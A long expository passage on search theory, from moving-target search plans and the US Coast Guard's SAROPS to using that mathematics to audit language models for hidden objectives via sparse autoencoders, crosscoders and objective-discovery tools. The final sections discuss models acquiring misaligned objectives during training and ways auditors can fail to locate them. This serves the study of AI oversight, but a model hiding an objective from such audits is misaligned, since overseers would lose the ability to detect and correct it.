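| Hour 1 | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.324 | 0.311 |
| Hour 2 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.540 |
| Hour 4 | 0.750 | – | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Hour 8 | 0.926 | – | – | 0.932 |

The longer the search a plan is designed for, the less it achieves in the first hour. If a crew follows the best four-hour plan and then gets four more hours, it can't reach the best eight-hour result, because the best eight-hour plan would have used the first four hours differently. The myopic plan avoids this problem because it chooses only the next step, so the crew can stop or continue at any time.

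The optimal plan's early disadvantage is much larger in the problem with uneven sonar. The chance of having found the target after one hour is 12 percent with the optimal plan and 24 percent with the myopic plan. After two hours, it is 26 percent and 37 percent, and the optimal plan moves ahead only in the third hour. The crew would do better with the myopic plan if it thought the chance of being called home after two hours was more than about 44 percent.

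A planner who is unsure of the end time can build that uncertainty into the goal. Brown and colleagues outline a method for finding a survivor alive when the survivor's remaining lifetime is random and may depend on location. Only effort before the survivor's death counts, which gives the planner a reason to search early. They worked out the method only for a stationary target and hadn't yet programmed it.

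They advised using the myopic plan whenever it comes close to the optimal one, as it did in most of their examples. That seems right for a submarine lost in open water, but the examples are too few to show how often the myopic plan is good enough elsewhere. Checking a particular case takes little computation, because most of the difference between the two plans usually shows up in the algorithm's second pass.

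### When the searcher can't go everywhere

Even a myopic plan can be awkward to fly because it may assign a slightly different amount of effort to each of dozens of cells. Brown and colleagues therefore tested a simpler plan that spreads each hour's effort evenly over a single rectangle. Their program centers the rectangle on the target distribution, aligns it with the distribution's widest direction, then chooses its length and width. If the distribution has several peaks, the program also tries rectangles around the two best ones.

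Restricting the search to rectangles lowers the detection probability only slightly in the fan problems. Rectangles achieve 0.802 in the first, against 0.818 for the optimal plan, and 0.922 when the final area is known, against 0.932. In both cases they're within half a percentage point of the myopic plan. The program may not find the best rectangles, so the loss from the restriction itself may be even smaller. Choosing rectangles by eye can be worse. In the second hour, one natural-looking rectangle gives 0.522, while the program's choice gives 0.539.

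Rectangles do less well when the target could flee in any direction. In another example, the target picks one of eight general headings and keeps to it. By the third hour the distribution is a ring with several peaks, which no single rectangle fits. After five hours, the rectangular plan has a 0.468 probability of detecting the target, compared with 0.505 for the optimal plan. The US Navy's patrol-aircraft command in the Pacific had nevertheless adapted the method for its planning by 1978, and the Coast Guard's present system also assigns aircraft to rectangles.

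A limit on the searcher's movement is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a searcher can only stay put or step to a neighboring cell, and each look finds a target in the same cell 63 percent of the time. The searcher stands in the middle of a row of five cells, and the target is stationary:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 (searcher) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

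With two looks left, a myopic searcher steps to cell 2, the better of the two neighbors, and then does best to look there again. This gives a 26 percent total chance of detection, while going to cell 4 and then cell 5 gives 38 percent. So a travel limit can make planning ahead worthwhile even when the target doesn't move.

The number of possible routes also grows very quickly. A searcher that can stay put or move to one of four neighboring cells has up to 78,125 routes over eight periods from a given starting cell, and about 10¹⁶ over 24. Brown's method can't reduce this number, because travel limits make the cells a searcher can reach in one period depend on where it was in the period before.

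Eagle's *The Optimal Search for a Moving Target When the Search Path Is Constrained* (1984) treats the problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a general model of someone who must act repeatedly without seeing the true state of a changing system. The planner tracks the target distribution and the searcher's current cell and works backward from the last period to find the best move in each situation.

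There are infinitely many possible target distributions, but the calculation is finite because the chance of detection for any fixed route is an average over the cells the target might be in, weighted by the probability of each cell. For each route, the planner can store the chance of detection if the target is in each cell, and discard the route if another from the same starting point is at least as good wherever the target is. The list of surviving routes can still become enormous. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, which uses moving-target search as an example, describes solving such problems exactly as intractable in general.

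*Branch and bound* avoids examining every route. It builds routes one step at a time and, for each partial route, computes an optimistic limit on how well any completion could do. If that limit is no better than the best full route found so far, it drops the partial route and all its completions. Stewart's *Experience with a Branch-and-Bound Algorithm* (1980) reports on a method of this kind for a single searcher, and Eagle and Yee's *An Optimal Branch-and-Bound Procedure for the Constrained Path, Moving Target Search Problem* (1990) gives one that is guaranteed to find the best route.

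The method's speed depends on the limit, which has to be quick to compute without being too optimistic. One choice is the expected *number* of detections, which can be added up look by look. It's never lower than the chance of finding the target at least once, because it counts a target twice if two looks would both find it. *Path constrained search problem with reward criterion* instead gets a limit by letting the searcher divide effort freely for the rest of the search, which turns the remainder into the easier kind of problem that Brown's algorithm solves.

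Adding searchers makes the problem harder still, because the value of each route depends on all the others. Dell, Eagle and colleagues (1996), in *Using Multiple Searchers in Constrained-Path, Moving-Target Search Problems*, found that guaranteeing an optimal solution took prohibitively long with more than one searcher, and developed six approximate methods instead. Eagle (1984), in *The Approximate Solution of a Simple Constrained Search Path Moving Target Problem*, studied a simpler compromise called the moving-horizon policy, in which the searcher plans a few periods ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The searcher looks further ahead than with a myopic plan, but never has to plan the whole search at once.

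Computers and integer-programming software have since extended what planners can solve. *Multi-Agent Search for a Moving and Camouflaging Target* (Lejeune, Royset and Ma, 2023) studies cases with up to 50 searchers, who may differ in speed, endurance and sensor quality. The model can limit how many searchers occupy one place at a time. The target moves at random and may become undetectable for a while, wherever it is.

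They minimise the chance that the search fails, as Brown does, but they require the number of searchers in each place to be a whole number. Integer-programming software handles straight-line functions much better than curved ones, so one of their approaches replaces the curve with tangent lines, solves that easier problem, and adds another tangent wherever the approximation is too loose. The problem takes much less computation if the target follows a Markov chain, because the program doesn't have to list the target's paths.

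Lejeune and colleagues can fix all the routes in advance, without solving a full POMDP, because their model has no false alarms, so nothing the searchers learn would change the plan. An auditor whose probe sometimes raises false alarms would lose this shortcut, since the best next step would depend on which alarms had gone off.

### When the motion law is wrong

Every gain from looking ahead depends on the motion law, and the fog-bank example shows how an error in that law can hurt the search. The crew expects the target either to stay in A (probability 0.6) or to drift after the first hour from B to C, under the fog (probability 0.4). Suppose the crew is wrong only about the timing, and a target that began in B had already reached C before the search started.

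| When a target in B leaves for C | Myopic plan | Look-ahead plan |
|---|---|---|
| After the first hour, as the crew believes | 0.594 | 0.640 |
| Before the search starts | 0.491 | 0.420 |

The look-ahead plan now does worse than the myopic plan. It spends most of the first hour in B to catch the target before it leaves, and all of that effort is wasted. The myopic plan wastes less effort only because it spends less time in B. A crew that knew the true timing would spend both hours in A and succeed 52 percent of the time.

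The crew would also overestimate its chances of success. It would expect the look-ahead plan to succeed 64 percent of the time, which is 22 percentage points too high. Its estimate for the myopic plan would be 10 points too high.

A failed search is only weak evidence that the crew has the timing wrong. The look-ahead plan fails 36 percent of the time if the crew is right about the timing and 58 percent of the time if it's wrong. If the crew initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the target leaves early, a failed search would raise that estimate only to 29 percent.

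An error in the other direction does no harm here. If the target in B never leaves, the look-ahead plan still succeeds 64 percent of the time, which is the best any plan could do. The crew therefore only needs to consider whether the target could escape earlier than expected. Of these two plans, the look-ahead plan would be better only if the crew were at least 61 percent sure that the target was still in B at the start.

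The crew can do better than either plan by treating the timing as uncertain and including each possible timing as a separate scenario. At even odds, the best plan spends 55 percent of the first hour in A and succeeds 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for the original myopic plan and 53.0 percent for the original look-ahead plan. *Optimal Motion Planning for Searching for Uncertain Targets*, by Walton, Gong and colleagues, covers search planning under a related kind of uncertainty, in which the target's motion depends on fixed quantities that the searcher doesn't know. Planning with scenarios only protects against errors that the planner has thought to include.

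Hong's recent comparison of believed and true chances of success covers only stationary targets. In one example, two cells have probabilities of two thirds and one third, and the target is in the likelier one. With a detection rate of 1 per hour in each cell and two hours to spend, the formulas give the optimal plan a believed chance of 65 percent and a true chance of 74 percent. A plan that spends more time on the likelier cell has a believed chance of 63 percent but a true chance of 82 percent. Had the target been in the other cell, this second plan would have found it 26 percent of the time and the optimal plan 48 percent.

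Hong also considers searchers who have conflicting target distributions. They can merge the distributions and plan for the result, or make a plan for each and average the plans. Merging the distributions can never do worse when judged by the merged probabilities, but averaging the plans can give a higher true chance of detection. A searcher with two rival motion laws would face a similar choice, but Hong's examples use stationary targets and don't settle which method is better in that case.

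Hong proves that the true chance of detecting a stationary target approaches 1 as the search goes on, as long as the searcher gave some probability to the target's actual location. A wrong map then delays detection but doesn't prevent it. There is no such guarantee for a moving target, because once it is under the fog bank, the crew can search indefinitely without finding it.

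## How the Coast Guard plans a search at sea

For a search at sea, the planner has to build the motion law for each case from guesses about what went wrong and from data on winds and currents. The US Coast Guard does this with a program called the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System, or SAROPS. It uses most of the theory described so far, but it plans only the next stage of a search rather than the whole search.

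The Coast Guard's first program of this kind was the Computer-Assisted Search Planning system (CASP), which went into service in 1974. Richardson, Stone and colleagues, in *Early maritime applications of particle filtering* (2003), recall writing the basic version between summer 1970 and mid-1971. Each particle consisted of a latitude, a longitude and a weight. The computer had so little memory that the program kept the particles on disk and read them in one at a time. Soon after a freighter and a tanker collided in the Gulf of Mexico in 1973, a colleague adapted CASP to estimate where 520 lost containers of cyanide had drifted and where they might come ashore.

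SAROPS replaced CASP in January 2007. *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2010) gives the fullest account of how it works. Kratzke and Stone worked at Metron, the company that developed the simulator and the planner, and Frost worked at the Coast Guard. The feature list on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS)* page still matches the paper's description.

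The Coast Guard is replacing its search-planning software. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 434/24* (2024), a notice to its units, version 2.5 would become unusable because the mapping software it runs on was obsolete. Crews could already train on version 3.0, a web-based replacement. In May 2025 they could still use only the old version for real searches, but the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 223/25* (2025) gives July to September of that year as the target for making the new one fully operational. A government contract forecast, listed in HigherGov's *SAROPS Engineering and Development* (2025), covers maintenance of the web version until July 2029. The Coast Guard is also rewriting its search and rescue policy, but the changes described in Shapiro's *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy* (2026) affect how officers classify emergencies and train for them, not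 how they plan searches.

### From a story to a cloud of particles

The search for John Aldridge shows the kind of information a planner starts with. Gurley and Stone recount that his partner, Anthony Sosinski, went to sleep at about 9 p.m., after their boat, the *Anna Mary*, had left Montauk for the fishing grounds. When Sosinski woke at 6 a.m., the boat was still running on autopilot. Aldridge could have gone overboard at any time in those nine hours, and so at any point along the boat's track.

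In SAROPS, the planner sorts such information into scenarios, each one a consistent story about what happened. The simplest gives a last known position and time, both with some uncertainty. Another spreads the possible starting points evenly over an area such as a fishing ground. For a boat under way, like the *Anna Mary*, the planner can use a "voyage" scenario and mark the regions the boat probably passed through. The program then picks a point in each region and joins the points into a path. The planner gives each scenario a weight and 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 particles.

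If the points on a voyage were independent of each other, about half the paths between two regions would cross from one side to the other, making the middle seem more probable than it is. SAROPS therefore makes a path that starts on the right tend to stay on the right. A setting controls the strength of this tendency, from −1 (always switch sides) to 1 (always keep the same relative position), and the developers set it to 0.7.

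Next, the program picks a time for each particle's accident. Without further information, it draws the time evenly from the whole voyage. Over Aldridge's nine hours, 28 percent of the particles would go overboard before 11:30 p.m., which is when the search team first assumed he had fallen. A planner can change the odds by adding a *hazard*, a region and a time interval in which an accident is 3, 5 or 10 times as likely per minute. For example, a tenfold hazard lasting until 11:30 would raise the early share to 79 percent. The other 21 percent would still cover the rest of the night, including 3:30 a.m., when Aldridge fell. If the planner ruled out the later hours, no particle would represent what happened.

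Each particle also has an *object type*, such as a person in the water or a life raft. The planner sets the probability of each type, and the program draws the type independently of when and where the accident happens. In the model, a crew is therefore as likely to reach its raft in a storm as in calm water. A planner who doubts this can enter the storm as a separate scenario with its own object-type probabilities.

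### How the particles drift

After the accident, currents and winds move the particle. A current carries a floating object at the current's speed. SAROPS takes current speeds from a grid of ocean data. It averages the speeds at the three nearest grid points, giving closer points more weight, and interpolates between the times in the data. It then adds a random error to each particle's eastward and northward speed at every time step.

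The correlation between one of these errors and a later one halves every hour, so it is 0.5 after one hour and 0.25 after two. This correlation greatly affects the size of the search area. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 knots in each direction, where a knot is one nautical mile per hour. If the program drew a fresh error every 10 minutes, most of the errors would cancel, and the particles would have a spread of only 0.3 nautical miles after 12 hours. If each particle kept one error throughout, the spread would be 2.4 nautical miles. With the hourly halving, it is 1.1 nautical miles.

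An object's *leeway* is the motion caused by wind pushing on the part of it above the water. SAROPS gives each particle a leeway rate, a percentage of the wind speed, and keeps it for the whole drift. It draws the rate from a bell curve whose center and width depend on the object type. For objects that the wind barely moves, it uses a distribution that can't go below zero, because a bell curve would send some particles upwind. Most objects also slide a little to one side of the wind's direction, and the program switches the side at random times.

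The object type matters so much because of leeway. If the wind is 20 knots and the leeway rate is 1 percent for a person in the water and 4 percent for a raft, the person moves downwind at 0.2 knots and the raft at 0.8. Starting from the same spot, they would be 3.6 nautical miles apart after six hours.

### What a failed search does to one particle

In CASP, planners looked up the probability of detection in manuals, and the program multiplied the weight of every particle in the search area by the same chance of a miss. SAROPS instead calculates how close the aircraft came to each particle on each straight leg of its path, accounting for the motion of both. A *lateral range curve* converts that distance into a chance of detection. The curve depends on the type of searcher, the type of object, and conditions such as the state of the sea.

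Suppose a particle represents a person in the water and is one of 5,000 particles in a scenario with a weight of 0.8. Its starting weight is 0.8/5,000, or 0.00016. A helicopter flies parallel tracks a mile apart, and three of them pass near the particle. A boat also passes near it once. The chances of detection below are made up for the example.

| Pass | Closest approach (nautical miles) | Chance of detection | Chance of a miss |
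|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter, leg 1 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Helicopter, leg 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Helicopter, leg 3 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Boat | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column together gives a 29 percent chance that every pass misses, so the particle's weight falls to 0.000047. The program does the same for every particle and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If the whole search had a 30 percent chance of success, the weights add up to 0.70 before rescaling, and rescaling raises this particle's weight to 0.000066. A particle with the same starting weight that no searcher came near would rise to 0.00023, over three times as much.

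A raft in the same place would be much easier to see. If its chances of detection on the four passes were 0.70, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.60, all four would miss it only 0.4 percent of the time. After four passes that found nothing, a planner who had thought a person and a raft equally likely at that spot should be 99 percent sure that anything there is a person.

The multiplication assumes that the legs fail independently, as in the basic theory. Glare, or clothing the color of the sea, could make detection less likely on every leg, and the particle would then lose too much weight.

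Repeated updates also gradually concentrate the weight on a few particles. Richardson and colleagues describe a US Navy program of the 1970s that corrected this by copying the heavy particles and deleting most of the light ones. CASP did not do this, and Kratzke and colleagues describe no such step in SAROPS. After several thorough searches, the map may therefore rest on far fewer useful particles than the planner asked for.

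Abi-Zeid, Morin and Nilo built a planner for the Canadian Coast Guard that uses the same formula for the chance of a miss. They write in *Decision Support for Planning Maritime Search and Rescue Operations in Canada* (2019) that several countries had search and rescue software at the time, but only SAROPS could plan a search using search theory.

### Choosing the rectangles

SAROPS assigns each aircraft or vessel a rectangle to cover with equally spaced parallel tracks. It uses only 85 percent of the distance the craft could travel in the time available, to leave time for maneuvering and checking possible sightings. A helicopter that flies at 90 knots for two hours could travel 180 miles, so its search pattern can be 153 miles long. With tracks a mile apart, it could search a rectangle of 15.3 by 10 miles in ten legs. The area searched is the usable distance times the track spacing, so tracks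 half a mile apart would cover half as much water.

The planner program has to balance how thoroughly the helicopter searches against how much area it covers. Suppose the helicopter's sweep width, the measure of how wide a strip it effectively searches, is half a mile. By the exponential formula, it would detect a target inside the rectangle it searches 39 percent of the time with tracks a mile apart, and 63 percent of the time with tracks half a mile apart. Suppose it can search a larger rectangle at the wider spacing or a smaller one at the narrower spacing. If the larger rectangle has a 40 percent chance of containing the target and the smaller one 28 percent, the overall chances of success are 15.7 and 17.7 percent, so the smaller rectangle is better. If the smaller one had only a 22 percent chance, the larger would be better.

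Two aircraft can't have overlapping rectangles, and neither can two ships, but a ship's rectangle may overlap an aircraft's. Each craft has a minimum track spacing, and its tracks can't be farther apart than the length of a leg.

To make a first plan, the program gives the first craft a one-cell rectangle at the most probable cell. It then adds or removes one row or column at a time until the chance of success stops rising. The next craft's rectangle starts at the cell that would be most probable if the first craft's search failed, and the program repeats this until every craft has a rectangle.

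The program then tries 12 kinds of small change to each rectangle. It alternates between removing overlaps while lowering the chance of success as little as possible, and raising the chance of success while adding as little overlap as possible. When this stops helping, it moves a random rectangle to the most probable remaining cell and refines the plan again. It continues until time runs out or the user stops it, then reports the best plan it has found. No small change would improve this plan, but a quite different arrangement might be better.

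The program has to evaluate many arrangements, so it estimates each one's chance of success from a random sample of 1,500 particles. It enlarges the sample if the estimate's standard deviation is more than 5 percent of the estimate. A plan with a 40 percent chance of success never needs more than 1,500, but one with a 10 percent chance could need up to 3,600. The program keeps the same sample throughout, which tends to inflate its estimates, so it evaluates the final plan on all the particles.

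### Planning one stage at a time

The random restarts use the idea behind Brown's condition, with searchers in place of time periods. When the program moves one craft's rectangle, it calculates the best new size from the target distribution given that all the other craft fail to find the target, including any that fly later in the same stage. The initial placement is more like the first pass of the forward–backward algorithm, because the program places each craft based only on the ones already placed.

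But SAROPS applies this idea only within a single stage of the search. In the usual cycle, it simulates the target's motion up to the next search, plans that search to maximize the chance of detection, and, if the search fails, updates the weights and repeats the process. It never runs the forward–backward algorithm over the whole search, so its plan is myopic from one stage to the next. For example, it doesn't postpone searching a likely area until tomorrow in order to catch a target that is about to drift out of reach elsewhere. Canada's planner also treats successive searches one at a time.

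Kratzke and colleagues don't explain this choice. It is reasonable for a drifting target in open water, because looking ahead usually gains little there and new information often arrives between stages. If fog were about to cover part of the search area, a planner using SAROPS would have to notice this and override the program.

The measure of success also leaves out whether the target is alive. SAROPS adds up the chances of finding the target over all the particles, whether they represent a living person or a body, so the most probable place to find someone may not be the best place to save a life. Survival estimates come from a separate calculation that uses the water temperature. In a 2009 article in Soundings, a boating magazine, the physiologist Mike Tipton describes a database of about 1,600 past cases, most of them in cold water, that controllers could use to check the longest anyone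 had survived in similar conditions. Tipton wanted controllers to stop looking for people who could no longer be alive and turn to those in immersion suits and life jackets.

### Does it find people?

Metron's *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman* says SAROPS led the Coast Guard to Aldridge, while Gurley and Stone, also of Metron, count him among the people it helped to save. The more modest claim fits the record better, because the search moved to the right area as a result of what Sosinski found on the boat, and even then the search patterns passed to one side of Aldridge. SAROPS probably helped by turning the revised story into patterns that a few aircraft could fly, but a single rescue can't show whether a plan drawn up by hand would have done as well.

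Tests with drifting buoys give better evidence, though only about the drift predictions. *Evaluation of Environmental Data for Search and Rescue II* (Roarty, Kohut and colleagues, 2022) describes a Coast Guard experiment that began in May 2016 with three clusters of three drifters, two south of Martha's Vineyard and one off New Jersey. The researchers compared the drifters' real positions with the center of the SAROPS probability map. With currents from a regional ocean model called ESPRESSO, the average error was 7 km after 24 hours and 18 km after 96 hours. Circles with those radii cover about 150 and 1,000 square kilometers.

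The error grew by a factor of about 2.6 between the first day and the fourth. It would have roughly doubled if it all came from errors that fade by half every hour, as the random errors in SAROPS do. The faster growth suggests that some errors in the current data last much longer, though the evidence is weak with so few drifters. If they do, the particles would spread too slowly on a long search and make the map look more certain than it should.

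The choice of current data can matter more than anything else in the planner. Roarty and colleagues scored several sources by adding up the distances between a drifter's predicted and actual positions, dividing by the distance it had traveled, and subtracting the result from 1, so a perfect prediction scores 1. Currents measured by shore-based radar scored 0.65 on a 6 km grid and 0.64 on a 2 km grid, while HYCOM, a widely used ocean model, scored 0.12. Yet from 2011 to 2014 the Coast Guard requested a HYCOM product most often, with 26 percent of all requests, while radar data made up only 5 percent. By 2017 the most requested source was ESPRESSO.

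These results come from some of the best-measured water in the country. In the *Soundings* article, Arthur Allen, a Coast Guard oceanographer who helped create SAROPS, says that good current data are hardest to find inshore, in small bays, estuaries and harbors. Futch and Allen (2019), in *Search and Rescue Applications*, add that remote waters have few observations against which to check the models. Drifters that mostly follow the water also provide little information about a raft's leeway. Measuring error from the center of the map doesn't test whether the map's spread is right. Testing that would require checking whether the areas that supposedly hold half the probability contain the drifter about half the time.

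All of these tests rely on a drifter that transmits its own position. To test a motion law for hidden objectives, an auditor would first need a model in which the objective's location is already known.

### How a search goes wrong

The worst error is to leave out the scenario that actually happened, because its weight is then zero and no failed search can raise it. In 2010 Kratzke and colleagues listed a "swimmer" model among the additions they were considering for SAROPS. Such a model might have covered Aldridge's swim to the buoy three years later.

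A planner can notice this kind of error when searches that should have succeeded keep failing. Suppose the planner initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that none of the scenarios is correct. If the searches so far would have found the target 95 percent of the time under the listed scenarios, their failure should raise that chance to 69 percent. It then makes more sense to question the witnesses again than to fly another search pattern. SAROPS won't do this calculation by itself, because its weights always add up to 1 over the scenarios it has.

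If the planner enters only a raft but the survivor is in the water, the particles drift too far downwind, and each failed search removes too much weight from the places the aircraft covered. In the example above, the program would leave a particle with 0.4 percent of its weight before rescaling, instead of the correct 29 percent. If the planner had entered both object types, the failed searches would have automatically shifted weight toward the person in the water. With only the raft in the model, the planner can't distinguish this error from a missing scenario until somebody finds the raft empty.

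Poor data on ocean currents are easier to catch. A crew can drop a buoy that reports its position and compare its track with the prediction, or the planner can run the case with two sources of current data and see whether the particles end up in different places. The planner can also correct the winds and currents by hand in SAROPS. If nobody makes these checks, bad current data shift all the particles in the same direction, and the aircraft may search the wrong area.

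Overestimating the chance of detection is the hardest error to notice during a search. Suppose an area has a 70 percent chance of containing the target, and the planner believes the aircraft would find a target there 80 percent of the time. After a failed search, the area's probability drops to 32 percent, and the program sends the next flights elsewhere. If the true detection rate was 40 percent, the area still has a 58 percent chance of containing the target and is the best place to look again. The planner can't tell from the failed search which rate is right. Only trials with objects in known positions, under similar conditions, can measure the detection rate.

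## What the location of an objective could mean, and how to follow it

In a search at sea, the cells are fixed areas of water that a drifting person moves through. A neural network has no such grid, so an auditor looking for a hidden objective has to choose the cells before the search mathematics applies. The cells must cover every case, or the probabilities can't add up to 1. The target must be in exactly one cell at a time, because the chance of failure is a sum over separate cells. Each cell must also keep its identity from one checkpoint to the next, or the motion law's probability of moving from cell i to cell j has no meaning.

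Current research methods suggest three ways to define the cells.

| Meaning of "location" | Cells | Motion between checkpoints | What the searcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature in the activations | Directions in the network's internal activity | The objective comes to depend on a different direction | Removes or amplifies features and watches the behaviour |
| An entry in a list | Written descriptions, such as "wins the grader's approval" | The behaviour comes to serve a different description | Tests cases where the descriptions predict different answers |
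| The strength of a tendency | Ranges of how often the model does one particular thing | The rate rises or falls | Runs many test conversations and counts |

### A feature in the activations

A *feature* is a direction in activation space that stands for something, such as plural nouns. Researchers look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Each direction in the dictionary could be a cell in the search.

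These cells don't cover every case, because the dictionary leaves out part of what the network computes. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. The dictionaries explained 99.96 percent of the variation in the model's activations, but nearly all of that variation lay along a single direction, and the dictionaries missed 33 percent of the rest. An auditor therefore needs an extra cell for "not in the dictionary" and should give it substantial probability.

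An objective may also occupy many features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) examines a model that learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. With a specialised dictionary, the effect levelled off after one feature, while with an ordinary dictionary it took 33. With no limit on the number of features, the specialised dictionary had no significant advantage. The number of features an ability occupies therefore depends partly on the dictionary, and the same is probably true of an objective.

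### An entry in a list

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a program that automatically builds a list of candidate objectives. It has a language model compare how successive checkpoints answered the same prompts and describe what changed. The program adds the description that best explains the part of the training reward that earlier entries leave unexplained, then repeats.

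In one run, the reward was meant to encourage helpfulness. The program's list gave a weight of 0.35 to specific, clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. The last weight means that permissiveness explains a small part of the reward alongside the other two, not that it has an 8% chance of being the objective, so here too the target is in several cells at once.

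The list may also omit the objective that matters. In 34 trials with this reward, Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective 58.8 percent of the time, compared with 44.1 percent for a fixed list of 15 objectives and zero for asking a language model for the whole list at once. Repeating the run may help only a little, because runs that use the same language model may miss the same objectives. The program also explains the reward, and that explanation may not show which objective the model's behaviour serves. If accuracy and the grader's approval always earn the same reward in training, the program can't distinguish between them.

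A written description keeps the same wording at every checkpoint, which helps an auditor follow the same objective, but people may disagree about what the description covers. Chen and colleagues showed participants sample responses and four possible descriptions. Participants picked the right description 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. An auditor would need to use the same judge and scoring rules at every checkpoint.

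### The strength of a tendency

For a single tendency, the cells could be "never", "less than once in 1,000 conversations", "between once in 1,000 and once in 100", and "more often". These cells meet all three conditions because they cover every case, the model is in exactly one of them, and they keep their meaning as long as the test stays the same.

The detection formula also applies. If a model does something in one of every 1,000 conversations, the probability of seeing it at least once in 500 test conversations is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39 percent. But the auditor can't direct effort to one cell, because the same conversations test every range at once. The auditor can only choose how many conversations to run on each checkpoint.

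The auditor must also know which tendency to measure, and two different objectives can produce the same tendency. Chen and colleagues track each candidate's average score across checkpoints but discard candidates whose scores don't follow a simple curve, such as steady growth or growth that levels off. This could exclude an objective that appears and then fades. Repeated measurements of tendencies are still the closest thing to data for a motion law.

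### Making whole patterns the cells

If an objective uses several features together, the usual update after a failed search can move a probability in the wrong direction. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a hidden objective, and any such objective would use both feature A and feature B. The auditor searches A for an hour, at a detection rate of 1 per hour, and finds nothing. The probability that B is involved should fall from 50 to 27 percent. A program that assumes one target in one cell would start with 25 percent on each feature and raise B's probability to 30 percent.

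The solution is to treat each whole pattern as a cell, so that "A and B together" is one cell and "A alone" is another. The mathematics barely changes. If the looks are independent, effort on any feature in the pattern counts toward finding it, just as effort anywhere along a moving target's path counts toward finding the target.

This approach creates a very large number of cells. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples, and a motion law for the pairs alone would need a table of about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ entries. Weighted lists have the same problem, since 15 objectives with five possible strengths each give 30 billion combinations. The auditor would have to choose a manageable number of patterns in advance, as a Coast Guard planner chooses scenarios, and any pattern left out would have zero probability.

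Testing features one at a time may also fail if each contributes only a little. The auditor would then have to remove or amplify the whole pattern at once, which requires a good guess about which features belong to it.

### Why features lose their identity

The obvious way to follow a feature through training is to fit a separate dictionary at each checkpoint and match features between dictionaries. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so feature 812 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 812 in the next. Researchers usually match features by direction instead, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common rule accepts a match at a similarity of 0.7 or more, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

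Matching can't recover a feature that the second dictionary never learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted dictionaries of 131,000 features to the same part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They used the same data and changed only the random starting values, yet the dictionaries shared only 30 percent of their features. An auditor who got this result from two checkpoints might conclude that 70 percent of the features had moved or vanished, even if the model hadn't changed. Before estimating a motion law this way, the auditor should fit two dictionaries to the same checkpoint to see how much apparent motion comes from the fitting.

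The features that matter most to a model's predictions can be the hardest to match. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. A few huge activation values put most of the variation along one direction, and each dictionary rebuilt that direction from a different set of features. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before fitting the dictionaries and added it back afterwards, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models. This solves only part of the problem, because the share of all features with a match stayed between 44 and 68 percent.

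Larger regions may be more stable than single features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run. A smaller group reappeared in almost none, but the features in that group spanned much the same region each time. The auditor could use that region as a cell, but its effective number of dimensions is about 60 percent of the whole space's, so finding the objective there would narrow down its location only slightly. The stable features make more useful cells, and they carried most of the information the model needed for its predictions.

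### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids matching by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for comparing layers and models.

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations a_c at the same layer, where c labels the checkpoint.
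2. Multiply each checkpoint's activations by its own encoder matrix E_c, add up the results, add a constant b, and set negative values to zero. This gives one shared code, f = max(0, Σ E_c·a_c + b), with one number for each feature.
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's activations from the shared code with that checkpoint's own decoder, as D_c·f plus a constant. The column of D_c for feature i, written d(c, i), gives the feature's direction and size at that checkpoint.
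4. Adjust all the encoders and decoders to reduce the total rebuilding error plus a penalty. The penalty adds up f_i times the length of d(c, i) over all features and checkpoints.

If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the activations at a checkpoint, the fit can lower the penalty by shrinking the length, or *norm*, of the feature's decoder there towards zero. A norm well above zero therefore suggests that the feature is present. To compare two checkpoints, researchers divide the later checkpoint's norm by the sum of both norms. For example, norms of 0.1 and then 0.9 give 0.9, which suggests that the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint.

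The feature keeps its number even if its direction changes. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, which are open language models with public checkpoints. Most features turned so sharply around training step 1,000 that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular, so matching by direction would have lost track of them. Most features that emerged during training lasted for over 60 percent of the checkpoints.

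That was *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Features may be less stable in later stages. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) ranks features by importance at each checkpoint. Many features dropped out of the top 50 from one checkpoint to the next during reinforcement learning, while the ranking changed much less during training on worked examples.

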